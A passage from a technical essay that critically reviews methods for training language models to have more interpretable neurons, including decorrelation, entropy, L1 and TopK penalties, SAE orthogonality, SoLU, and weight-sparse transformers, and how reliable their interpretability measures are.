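Silent neurons are harder to deal with, because $p(c)$ is zero divided by zero for a neuron that never fires, and its score depends on how the code handles that case. If the code returns zero, each silent neuron counts as perfectly specialised, and a layer can lower its average entropy from 2 bits to 1.3 by switching off 35% of its neurons without changing the rest. Excluding silent neurons from the average does not fully solve this, because a neuron that fires faintly on a single token also scores zero. $H$ depends only on the shares of activation, not the amount, so a network could route most of its computation through a few thoroughly mixed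 neurons, leave the others almost idle, and still have a low average entropy. Weighting each neuron by its total activation would close this particular loophole.

$H$ can also give a bad score to a neuron that is easy to describe, and training on $H$ then penalises that neuron. Consider a neuron that fires on every token inside a quotation and nowhere else. If the categories are fiction, news, academic writing and online forums, it may score close to 2 bits. The network can lower the penalty by splitting it into four neurons, one for quotations in each category. Each has an entropy of zero and is still easy to read, but the network now uses four neurons for one idea, and someone studying it has to find and connect four descriptions. If the network has no spare neurons, it may keep the quotation signal only for fiction, or spread it over neurons that already do other work in each category.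 Spreading the signal lowers the average entropy but makes the neurons more polysemantic.

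## Language models trained to have uncorrelated or specialised neurons

The derivations above show that a network could satisfy either penalty without becoming easier to interpret, but they don't show what happens in real training. *Training for Interpretability* tried both penalties on a small language model, together with two ways of limiting how many neurons fire.

### The TinyStories experiment

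The model is a GPT-2-style transformer with 6 layers and about 30 million parameters, nearly two-thirds of them token embeddings. It was trained on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each setting had one training run of 50,000 steps from scratch, and the runs differed only in the interpretability term in the loss or the activation function. The decorrelation and context-entropy penalties were each tried at weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the activations, was tried at 0.001 and 0.01. TopK gating, which adds nothing to the loss, keeps the 10% (or 25%) of neurons with the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

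The measure of capability is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The polysemanticity score is the neurons' context entropy, and the hand ratings cover 20 random neurons per setting.

| Setting | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity score | Neurons rated monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8 | – | 5 of 20 |
| Decorrelation, weight 0.01 | about 21.3 | +15% | 4 of 20 |
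| Context entropy, weight 0.001 | about 20.3 | −20% | 7 of 20 |
| L1, weight 0.001 | about 22.8 | −5% | – |
| TopK, 10% | about 20.5 | −30% | 9 of 20 |

(The essay gives one hand rating for each penalty and does not say which weight it belongs to.)

At a weight of 0.01, the decorrelation penalty cut the correlation between neurons by about 40%, as intended, but the neurons became more polysemantic. Wishful analysis is an unlikely explanation for this result, because the author had expected the opposite. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an earlier essay in the same series, argued that orthogonality would make individual neurons easier to interpret.

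The essay's explanation is that uncorrelated neurons need not be monosemantic. That accounts for why polysemanticity might stay the same, but not why it would rise. Correlated features could explain the rise, because the penalty is then lower for neurons that mix features than for neurons that each represent one, but the essay does not test this. Alternatively, the penalty may have damaged the model, and a worse model may have less specialised neurons. The L1 result is some evidence against that, because the L1 model's perplexity worsened by twice as much and its polysemanticity score still fell slightly.

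The context-entropy penalty worked best at its lowest weight, where the polysemanticity score fell by about 20% and perplexity rose by half a point. At 0.01, perplexity rose further without a proportional improvement in the score. At 0.1, the model largely collapsed, and the score got worse even though training was minimising it directly. This was a failure of optimisation rather than an instance of Goodhart's law, which requires the proxy to improve.

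The 20% improvement is hard to interpret because the author evaluated the penalty with the same kind of score that the model was trained on. Nearly any penalty that gradient descent can lower would pass this test. The hand ratings are the closest to a second measure, and they differ by two neurons out of 20. While inspecting these neurons, the author also noticed that they specialised in broad categories rather than fine-grained concepts, which is what a score built on a list of categories would reward.

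The essay describes the categories and the formula only in words, so a reader can't check whether the score has the faults derived above, such as depending on how common each category is. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that standard measures of polysemanticity partly track shared word forms, and this score may too. A neuron that fires for both "financial bank" and "river bank" counts as polysemantic, although it may only be detecting the word "bank" before the model has worked out which meaning applies. If the decorrelated model had more neurons of this kind, its score would rise without the neurons becoming hard to describe.

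The hand ratings are inconclusive. The decorrelated network had four monosemantic neurons and the baseline had five. Even the largest gap from the baseline, nine against five, would occur by chance in about one in three comparisons if the two networks had equal shares of monosemantic neurons. Because each setting was run only once, it is unclear how much the automated score varies between networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and therefore whether a 15% change is large.

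In this experiment, decorrelation raised measured polysemanticity. No setting shows context entropy improving while understanding got worse. The decorrelation result also does not show which of the two failures occurred, because the essay includes only one unpenalised network, which is not enough to tell whether correlation between neurons ever tracked polysemanticity.

### Decorrelation in preference training

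Yan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about decorrelation. They added their penalty $\lVert \mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^\top - \mathbf{I}\rVert_F^2$, with a weight of 0.0001, to the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), applying it in one layer at a time. DPO fine-tunes an already trained model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected. They tested two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and one 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on three datasets, which covered toxic text, reframing negative thoughts, and sycophancy.

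GPT-3.5 judged whether each model's outputs met the criteria. The penalty beat plain DPO in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On the toxicity data, it raised the share of acceptable outputs from the Llama 2 base model from 44% to 56%. The reward margin, which measures how much more the model has come to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one, was also larger throughout training, on both training and held-out data. The results depended heavily on the layer, with middle layers working best for toxicity and very early ones for reframing.

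These results are about preference learning, and a model can get better at that without becoming more readable. DPO tends to overfit when preference data is scarce, and Yan and colleagues suggest that a penalty pushing the model to use more varied features counteracts this. Their explanation doesn't require the neurons to be readable.

They use three further proxies to argue that the neurons became more monosemantic. The first is the decorrelation score, which the training optimised. The second is the variance across the dimensions of a layer's activations, which they treat as a sign of sparsity, and they treat sparsity as a sign of monosemanticity. For the third, they translated the most prominent dimensions of each layer into vocabulary tokens. In the model trained on toxicity data, layer 8 gives fragments such as "andenburg" and "mitt", while layer 32 gives "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked".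 But this compares early layers with late ones in a penalised model, so it is not evidence about the effect of the penalty. Late layers should translate better with or without the penalty, because they are closer to where the model produces tokens.

They also wanted to show that decorrelation is a valid proxy. They used GPT-2 models and a different proxy, the product of a neuron's bias and the size of its input weights. Plain DPO raised this product in GPT-2's early layers and raised decorrelation in Llama, and they took the similar trend as support. Llama has no bias terms, so the product can't be computed for it, and the support comes from comparing trends in different models. The study included no human ratings of neurons.

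This result is also hard to compare with the TinyStories one, because the two may concern different quantities. Yan and colleagues measure 1 minus the cosine similarity between activations on 1,000 texts per dataset, which compares inputs, whereas the TinyStories penalty compares neurons. The formula for the loss could describe either comparison, since $\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^\top$ compares neurons if each row of $\mathbf{z}$ is a neuron, and inputs if each row is an input.

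The two comparisons are related. Let $\mathbf{Z}$ have one row per neuron and one column per input. For any such matrix,

$$\lVert \mathbf{Z}^\top\mathbf{Z} \rVert_F = \lVert \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{Z}^\top \rVert_F,$$

where the left side contains the similarities between inputs and the right side those between neurons. If every input's activations have length 1, as in their normalised version, then making the inputs less similar has to reduce the right side as well. But the right side also includes the diagonal of $\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{Z}^\top$, which holds each neuron's total activity. A network can reduce it by spreading activity more evenly over its neurons, and leave the overlap between different neurons as it was. So a rise in their measure is compatible with neurons that are less correlated, or merely more equally busy.

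The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. They differ in the stage of training and possibly in the axis, and they share no measure of monosemanticity. Only the TinyStories experiment looked at what individual neurons respond to and compared the result with an unpenalised model, and in that experiment the penalty did not help.

### Orthogonality penalties in sparse autoencoders

Decorrelation is more promising in SAEs than in a language model's own neurons, for two reasons. First, an orthogonality penalty on an SAE usually applies to the dictionary directions rather than the activations, so a latent for recipes and one for quantities in grams can still fire together often, provided they point in different directions. Second, an SAE has to be sparse. Mixing two latents by a rotation would normally make both fire where one was enough, so the sparsity constraint discourages the rotated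 solutions that a decorrelation penalty alone cannot rule out.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) designed *OrtSAE* to fix two known faults of SAEs. In feature absorption, a latent that seems to mean "starts with E" fails to fire on "elephant" because a separate latent for "elephant" fires instead. In feature composition, the SAE learns one latent for "red square" instead of one for "red" and another for "square". Both faults produce similar directions, so they penalise similarity. For each direction, the penalty finds the most similar other direction within a random eighth of the dictionary, then averages the squares of these similarities.

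They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and compared them with two alternatives. BatchTopK is the same SAE without the penalty. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the small ones have to learn the broad features. The comparison they repeated on a later layer of Gemma, and on Llama 3 8B, shows the pattern well:

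| Model and SAE | Mean similarity to nearest direction | Composition | Absorption | Spurious-correlation removal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
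| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE scores best on the measure in the first numerical column, which is close to what it optimises. The composition score is not very independent of that measure, because it tests how well a second, smaller SAE can rebuild the dictionary directions from shared parts, and directions that barely resemble each other have few parts to share. Random directions would probably do well on it too. The same applies to two other reported gains, fewer clusters of similar directions and more directions without a counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary, because cosine similarity defines both.

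Absorption and spurious-correlation removal are better second measures, since they depend on when latents fire and on the effect of switching them off. The removal test deletes latents for an irrelevant property, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On both measures, OrtSAE beats the unpenalised SAE but loses to the Matryoshka SAE, even though OrtSAE's directions are more orthogonal. So the penalty brought a real improvement, but orthogonality is a poor guide to which SAE is best. Plausibly, low similarity is partly a result of well-separated features, and a penalty that lowers similarity directly gets only some of the benefit of separating them. The Matryoshka SAE does explain less of the variance on Gemma, at 81% against OrtSAE's 84%.

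The penalty made almost no difference, at any sparsity level, to three other measures: auto-interpretability scores; sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept; and RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single attribute of, say, a city without disturbing the others. Judging by these scores, the individual latents of OrtSAE are about as easy to describe as those of an ordinary SAE.

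In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned an existing SAE with a penalty on the squared overlaps between its directions. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems, so that all information had to pass through the nearly orthogonal dictionary. They wanted to make the model easier to control. If two directions $\mathbf{f}_j$ and $\mathbf{f}_k$ have unit length, adding an amount $\delta$ of the first also changes a reading along the second by $\delta\,\langle \mathbf{f}_j, \mathbf{f}_k\rangle$, so orthogonal directions should allow cleaner edits.

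The test used 12 latents for men's first names and 30 word problems. Whenever the latent for one name fired, the researchers switched it off and inserted the latent for another name, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time with no penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, with no significant loss of accuracy on the mathematics. Automated interpretability scores also stayed constant.

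Other measures of interference changed less consistently as the penalty increased. Miller and colleagues checked how much of the original answer, apart from the name, survived the swap. Without a penalty, the longest token sequence shared by both versions covered 76.3% of the original. It covered 74.6% and 73.0% at the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% at the strongest. Comparing which latents fired before and after the swap showed the same pattern, with weak penalties worse than none and the strongest slightly better. The directions became steadily more orthogonal as the penalty increased, so between no penalty and the middle setting, the proxy improved while both measures of isolation got worse.

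Orthogonality terms can also have useful side effects. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) adds one to discourage duplicate latents, such as several latents for "dog", and reports that it also greatly reduced the number of latents that never fire.

Orthogonality worked better in the SAE studies than in the TinyStories model. It reduced specific faults and made some edits more reliable, but it did not raise the scores that come closest to measuring whether a latent is easy to understand.

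### Limiting how many neurons fire

L1 and TopK instead restrict neuron activity. In the TinyStories experiment, an L1 penalty of 0.001 lowered the share of active neurons from about 85% to 60%, but raised perplexity by 3 points and reduced the polysemanticity score by only 5%. According to the essay, this is because L1 shrinks all activations without forcing a choice between them. This can happen because a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, can halve every activation and double the weights applied to it. This halves the penalty without changing what the network computes.

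The large drop in performance may be due to the L1 weight, since the author tried only two values. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) recommends a weight of 0.00002 for training language models. At that weight, more than 30% of neurons stay inactive through a whole training step of about a million tokens, with no evident harm to performance. (The weights in the two studies may not be on the same scale, because that depends on whether the code sums or averages the activations.) That study used L1 to improve speed and memory use, and it leaves open whether L1 makes neurons more readable.

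TopK at 10% gave the best figures in the TinyStories experiment, but about 35% of its neurons never fired on the validation data. The essay does not say whether the code gives these silent neurons an entropy of zero or leaves them out. If it gives them zero, and the baseline has no silent neurons, they alone would lower the score by about 35%. The reported drop is only about 30%, so the neurons that still fire would be about 8% more polysemantic than the baseline's (0.70/0.65 ≈ 1.08). If the code leaves silent neurons out, the improvement in the score is genuine. The essay's best result could therefore be either a success or an artefact, though the hand ratings weakly favour a success.

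In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied TopK to the activations passed from one layer to the next, in all but the last two layers, and trained models of up to 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens. In a 24-layer model of width 1,024, each TopK layer kept only 64 activations. Token entropy, which measures how evenly a neuron's activation is spread over the vocabulary, was roughly 8 to 9.5 in most layers of the ordinary model and between 6 and 7 in the TopK model. The paper gives exact formulas for its entropy scores.

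Sparsity alone could produce a drop of that size. A gate that keeps 64 of 1,024 activations leaves the average neuron active one-sixteenth of the time. A neuron might at first respond equally to every token in some set, and then respond equally to only a sixteenth of them. Its entropy would fall by ln 16, or about 2.8, even if the remaining tokens had nothing in common.

Takahashi and colleagues' second score, semantic entropy, is supposed to detect whether the tokens that activate a neuron most have something in common. It measures how widely the similarities between pairs of these tokens are spread. TopK lowered it from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. But tokens that are all equally unrelated also have a narrow spread of similarities, so they would also score well. The average similarity would have been more informative.

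They also tested some neurons causally. When they raised the activation of a neuron they had labelled "number", a story that began "Once upon a time" turned into a string of number words. The neuron clearly affects the topic, but they chose their few examples from neurons with low semantic entropy, so the results are weak evidence about the other neurons. They describe accuracy on standard tests as "largely on par with the baseline", but in the 24-layer model of width 1,024, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 56% to 31%, where guessing among four answers would give 25%.

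The strongest evidence for TopK comes from *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026). They also used TinyStories, with a 5-layer model, but made the MLP layers very wide and set the gate so that only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer fire on each token. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that had almost stopped firing. This kept the share of dead neurons at 3.5%, although it rose to 22.9% when they doubled the width again.

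The second measure was the auto-interpretability score of 100 random neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the examples that activated it most strongly, then had to use that description to distinguish 10 passages that activate the neuron from 10 that do not.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Auto-interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss as the TopK model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
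| Ordinary, same width as the TopK model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| TopK, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. The models weren't trained to improve this score, and TopK wins both comparisons by far more than the margin of error, so width alone doesn't explain the gain. The test may be somewhat easier for sparse neurons, because if a neuron fires on only one token in a thousand, a passage that activates it stands out more from random text. But Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept in each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Individual predictions also relied mainly on small groups of neurons. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95% of the full model's probability for the next token with all the others switched off, and the median was 12.

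The TopK model needs eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Across 35 combinations of width and sparsity, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an estimated 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. These results all come from very small models trained on children's stories with a single random seed.

*Training for Interpretability* reports that SAEs trained on its finished TopK network had a lower L0 but a higher reconstruction error than SAEs trained on the baseline. The essay takes this as a possible case of Goodhart's law, in which the network looks sparse while its features remain entangled. But L0 and reconstruction error trade off against each other in any SAE, so the two results may just be different points on the same curve. A fair comparison would hold either L0 or reconstruction error fixed.

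Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one layer of a network whose units they knew, giving the SAE exactly the right number of latents and the right sparsity. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the closest SAE direction was 0.465, where a perfect match would be 1. The SAE largely failed to find the neurons even though they were readable, so an SAE's poor results on a TopK network are weak evidence that the network's own neurons are entangled.

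## Neurons made easier to read, as judged by people

Most of the scores so far came from a formula or a language model, and where people did rate neurons, they rated only about 20 per network. An older Anthropic study, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), relied much more on human judgement. The researchers changed a transformer's architecture to make its neurons easier to read, then rated 660 neurons without knowing which network each came from. The models are long outdated, but the study is still relevant because the researchers also worked out how their networks could look more readable than they were.

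### The SoLU activation function

A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $x$, and then applies an activation function. Transformers of the time often used GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own $x$. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

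The fractions sum to 1 across the layer, so a neuron with a large $x$ takes most of the total and leaves little for the others. They illustrate this with layers of four neurons:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(4,1,4,1) \approx (2,0,2,0), \quad \mathrm{SoLU}(4,0,0,0) \approx (4,0,0,0), \quad \mathrm{SoLU}(1,1,1,1) = \left(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14\right).$$

In SoLU, large values suppress small ones. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. SoLU should therefore discourage superposition.

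With SoLU alone, the neurons seemed much more readable, but the networks performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger networks. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, after the SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. With this change, networks of every size from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

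### How LayerNorm restores what SoLU shrinks

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector of activations and divides the result by the standard deviation. Shrinking every activation by the same factor shrinks the standard deviation by that factor too, so LayerNorm's output stays the same.

Suppose one feature has its own neuron, and another is spread over all four neurons in an alternating pattern:

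| Feature | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread over four neurons | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

After SoLU, the other feature's largest activation is almost nine times the spread feature's. LayerNorm then gives the two vectors the same length and returns the spread feature to exactly its original values.

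If both features occur together, the input is (5, −1, 1, −1), and the output after LayerNorm is almost the same as for the first feature alone. The spread feature disappears only when a feature with its own neuron is present. This fits the hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues that SoLU creates two tiers of features, in which those aligned with neurons dominate whenever they occur and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

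The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so LayerNorm cancels it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \cdot e^x).$$

A network with the activation function $x \cdot e^x$ would therefore compute the same outputs from the same weights. But the researchers inspected activations before the LayerNorm, where the denominator still matters because it varies from token to token and so affects which passages appear to activate a neuron most strongly. Two networks with identical behaviour could get different ratings.

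### The blinded ratings

Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU networks at five sizes, taking 60 neurons from each network. They took another 60 from a 16-layer network that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Three of the researchers rated the neurons. For each one, the rater typically saw 20 passages on which the neuron fired strongly, with the firing highlighted, and spent one to two minutes looking for a pattern. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

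| Network size | Ordinary network | SoLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% interpretable | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

Up to 40 layers, the comparison covers 240 neurons of each kind, and the gap is far too large to be chance. At 64 layers, the figures correspond to 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, a gap that would arise by chance in about one in three comparisons if the networks were equally readable. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts, which a rater can't recognise in two minutes, or that something about deep networks weakens the effect of SoLU. The network with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the other two of its size, so SoLU may not account for all of the gap even in the smaller models.

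One rater found a larger effect than the other two, judging about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable, rather than 40%, compared with 60% for SoLU. This rater seemed less willing to overlook small activations, and the paper tentatively suggests that SoLU's advantage may be larger under a stricter standard. A less favourable explanation is that SoLU shrinks small activations before anybody sees them, so a strict rater would find less to object to even if the network still used those activations.

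Blinding kept the raters from favouring their own design, but it could not make the test a valid measure of interpretability. The raters saw passages where the neuron fired. They saw passages where it should have fired but didn't only if these happened to be nearby, so a neuron that responds to only a few kinds of phrase about music could pass as a general music neuron.

### Weak activations

To check whether features were hidden in small activations, Elhage and colleagues looked at examples from the whole range of activation levels, before and after the LayerNorm. One of them examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when the words described body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This would be expected if features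 spread across neurons passed through SoLU as small activations and LayerNorm then enlarged them. The researchers warned that the check was informal and unblinded, so it might be biased, but they found the effect striking enough to believe. They had the same impression of other neurons they examined.

The researchers later added a caveat about the ratings. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. They had hoped this would correlate with monosemanticity in general, but further experiments made them more pessimistic, especially about cases where someone tries to make the large activations look clean. They now think the ratings are probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic architectures. This is close to Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because their doubts were greatest for networks built to do well on the measure.

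Even so, the original paper called SoLU an improvement overall. It acknowledged that the hidden features were probably harder to study than in an ordinary network, and that someone looking only at SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood everything. But the researchers understood many more features than before. They had made almost no progress on the early layers of ordinary models despite considerable effort, but in SoLU models they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

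Some of these neurons passed a second test. In a one-layer model, the weights show directly which next tokens a neuron makes more likely. One neuron appeared to fire on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and its weights favoured random mixed-case strings over English words. The ratings were not based on this information, so at least some of the new readability was real.

More readable neurons help people discover some of what a network does, even if other features are hidden as a result. But when the aim is to confirm that a network does not do something, hidden features could be worse than neurons that are obviously hard to read.

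Bricken and colleagues, at the same company, later concluded that they could not make a language model fully monosemantic by changing its architecture. They report that they even trained models in which only one neuron fires at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. They attribute this to the training loss, which can favour polysemantic neurons, as in their one-neuron example. Their result doesn't rule out a large partial improvement, such as the one Korznikov and colleagues got from TopK gating.

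### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons rather than the number that fire, though they also imposed mild activation sparsity (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a person to follow.

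They measure interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removes as many nodes (neurons and similar units) as it can while the model still reaches a fixed loss, replacing each removed node with its average activation. The score is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between the remaining nodes, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on general text.

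Part of this advantage is built into the measure, because training removes weights and the score counts them. A circuit in an ordinary network can have many edges even if it has few nodes. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also studied three circuits by hand, for about a day each. They chose tasks that looked simple. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening quote and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

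Gao and colleagues used the circuit for nested lists to test their understanding. The circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a small circuit.

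These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

A replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, measured circuits by their nodes, which removes the built-in advantage. On two of three English-language tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the ordinary model. On the third, only some of them did. The circuits also looked readable, but several turned out to misdescribe the network:

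- The author made up a nonsense task in which the model should predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- One node responded to female names in the pruned network, but to male names in the original.
- The full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of sentences about two people of the same gender. Many pruning runs, which used only sentences about people of different genders, produced circuits that almost always got these sentences wrong.

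LayerNorm also contributes to the problem. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and the final LayerNorm then enlarges whatever is left, so a few nodes with small effects can determine the output. Fixing the LayerNorm scale at its value in the original network made the circuits much larger, but improved their generalisation in only one of the two models tested.

The author replaced removed nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits for the same loss, but later suspected that using averages might have been more faithful, with a circuit of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Choosing the method that scored better therefore probably made the explanations worse. Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may be more accurate than the author's. The author criticises only the pruning and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse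 Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which examines single weights instead of whole circuits, offers some support for the training. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in ordinary models.

### Positive and negative activations

It is unclear how to count the quotation-mark neuron, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. It distinguishes the two and is easy to understand, but a score that ignores the sign would count it as responding to both.

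In many current language models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The neuron has little effect when the gate is nearly closed, but when the gate is open, the other number can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream, so positive activations push the output towards $\mathbf{w}$ and negative ones push it away. In the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe, the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so a rater who saw just the most positive activations would miss what the neuron does.

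This is why Cammarata counts the two poles of a neuron separately. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards also changed between the two projects, so one can't attribute the difference to the way of counting alone.

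Whether a neuron scores as readable can depend, though, on whether its positive and negative activations are scored together or separately. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on recipes and equally strongly negative on chess notation. Its context entropy, calculated from the size of its activations, is 1 bit, the same as for a neuron that responds identically to both. Scored separately, the positive and negative activations each have an entropy of zero. Training to reduce the combined entropy would push the network to use two neurons for what one was already doing readably. A score based only on positive activations would miss the neuron's response to chess.

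Scoring the poles separately fixes this, but it also automatically makes the scores look better. The poles' average entropy, weighted by activation, can never exceed the entropy of the whole neuron, so scores per pole aren't comparable with older scores per neuron. The split by sign is at least not arbitrary, because the two signs have opposite effects on the output. The split can't explain the low ratings of ordinary neurons in the SoLU study, since GeLU activations never fall below about −0.17.

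Tigges and colleagues recently studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter this little, judging a neuron by its strongest ones is a reasonable shortcut, as long as the rater looks at both the highest and the lowest. This shortcut would be least reliable in a design like SoLU, where a later step enlarges the weak activations.

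That figure probably makes the model look simpler than it is. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, and that expert processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once that expert is included. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by type. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. It has also announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

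Cammarata's Titanic neuron also responds, more weakly, to other sea voyages and steam engines, and the 90% depends partly on whether a rater counts these as the same concept. Shone and Dunlap test more narrowly whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time, and find that this happens in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times, so the result does not mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic.

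Other tests depend less on what a rater counts as one concept. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons can be used to describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents, without the second network that SAEs require. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

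## Tests where the true features are known

Raters disagree about what counts as one concept partly because nobody knows which features a language model really uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up the features themselves. They choose a set of directions, decide how often each is present, and add up the ones that are present to get artificial activations. Then they train an SAE on these activations as they would for a real model, with the same proxy and without giving it the directions, and check whether its latents match the directions.

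### Reconstruction error when too few latents are active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used this design to study L0 in *Sparse but Wrong*. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice. They train SAEs at several values, plot reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the type of SAE with the lowest error at a given L0. In a toy model, however, L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present at once, which *Sparse but Wrong* calls the true L0.

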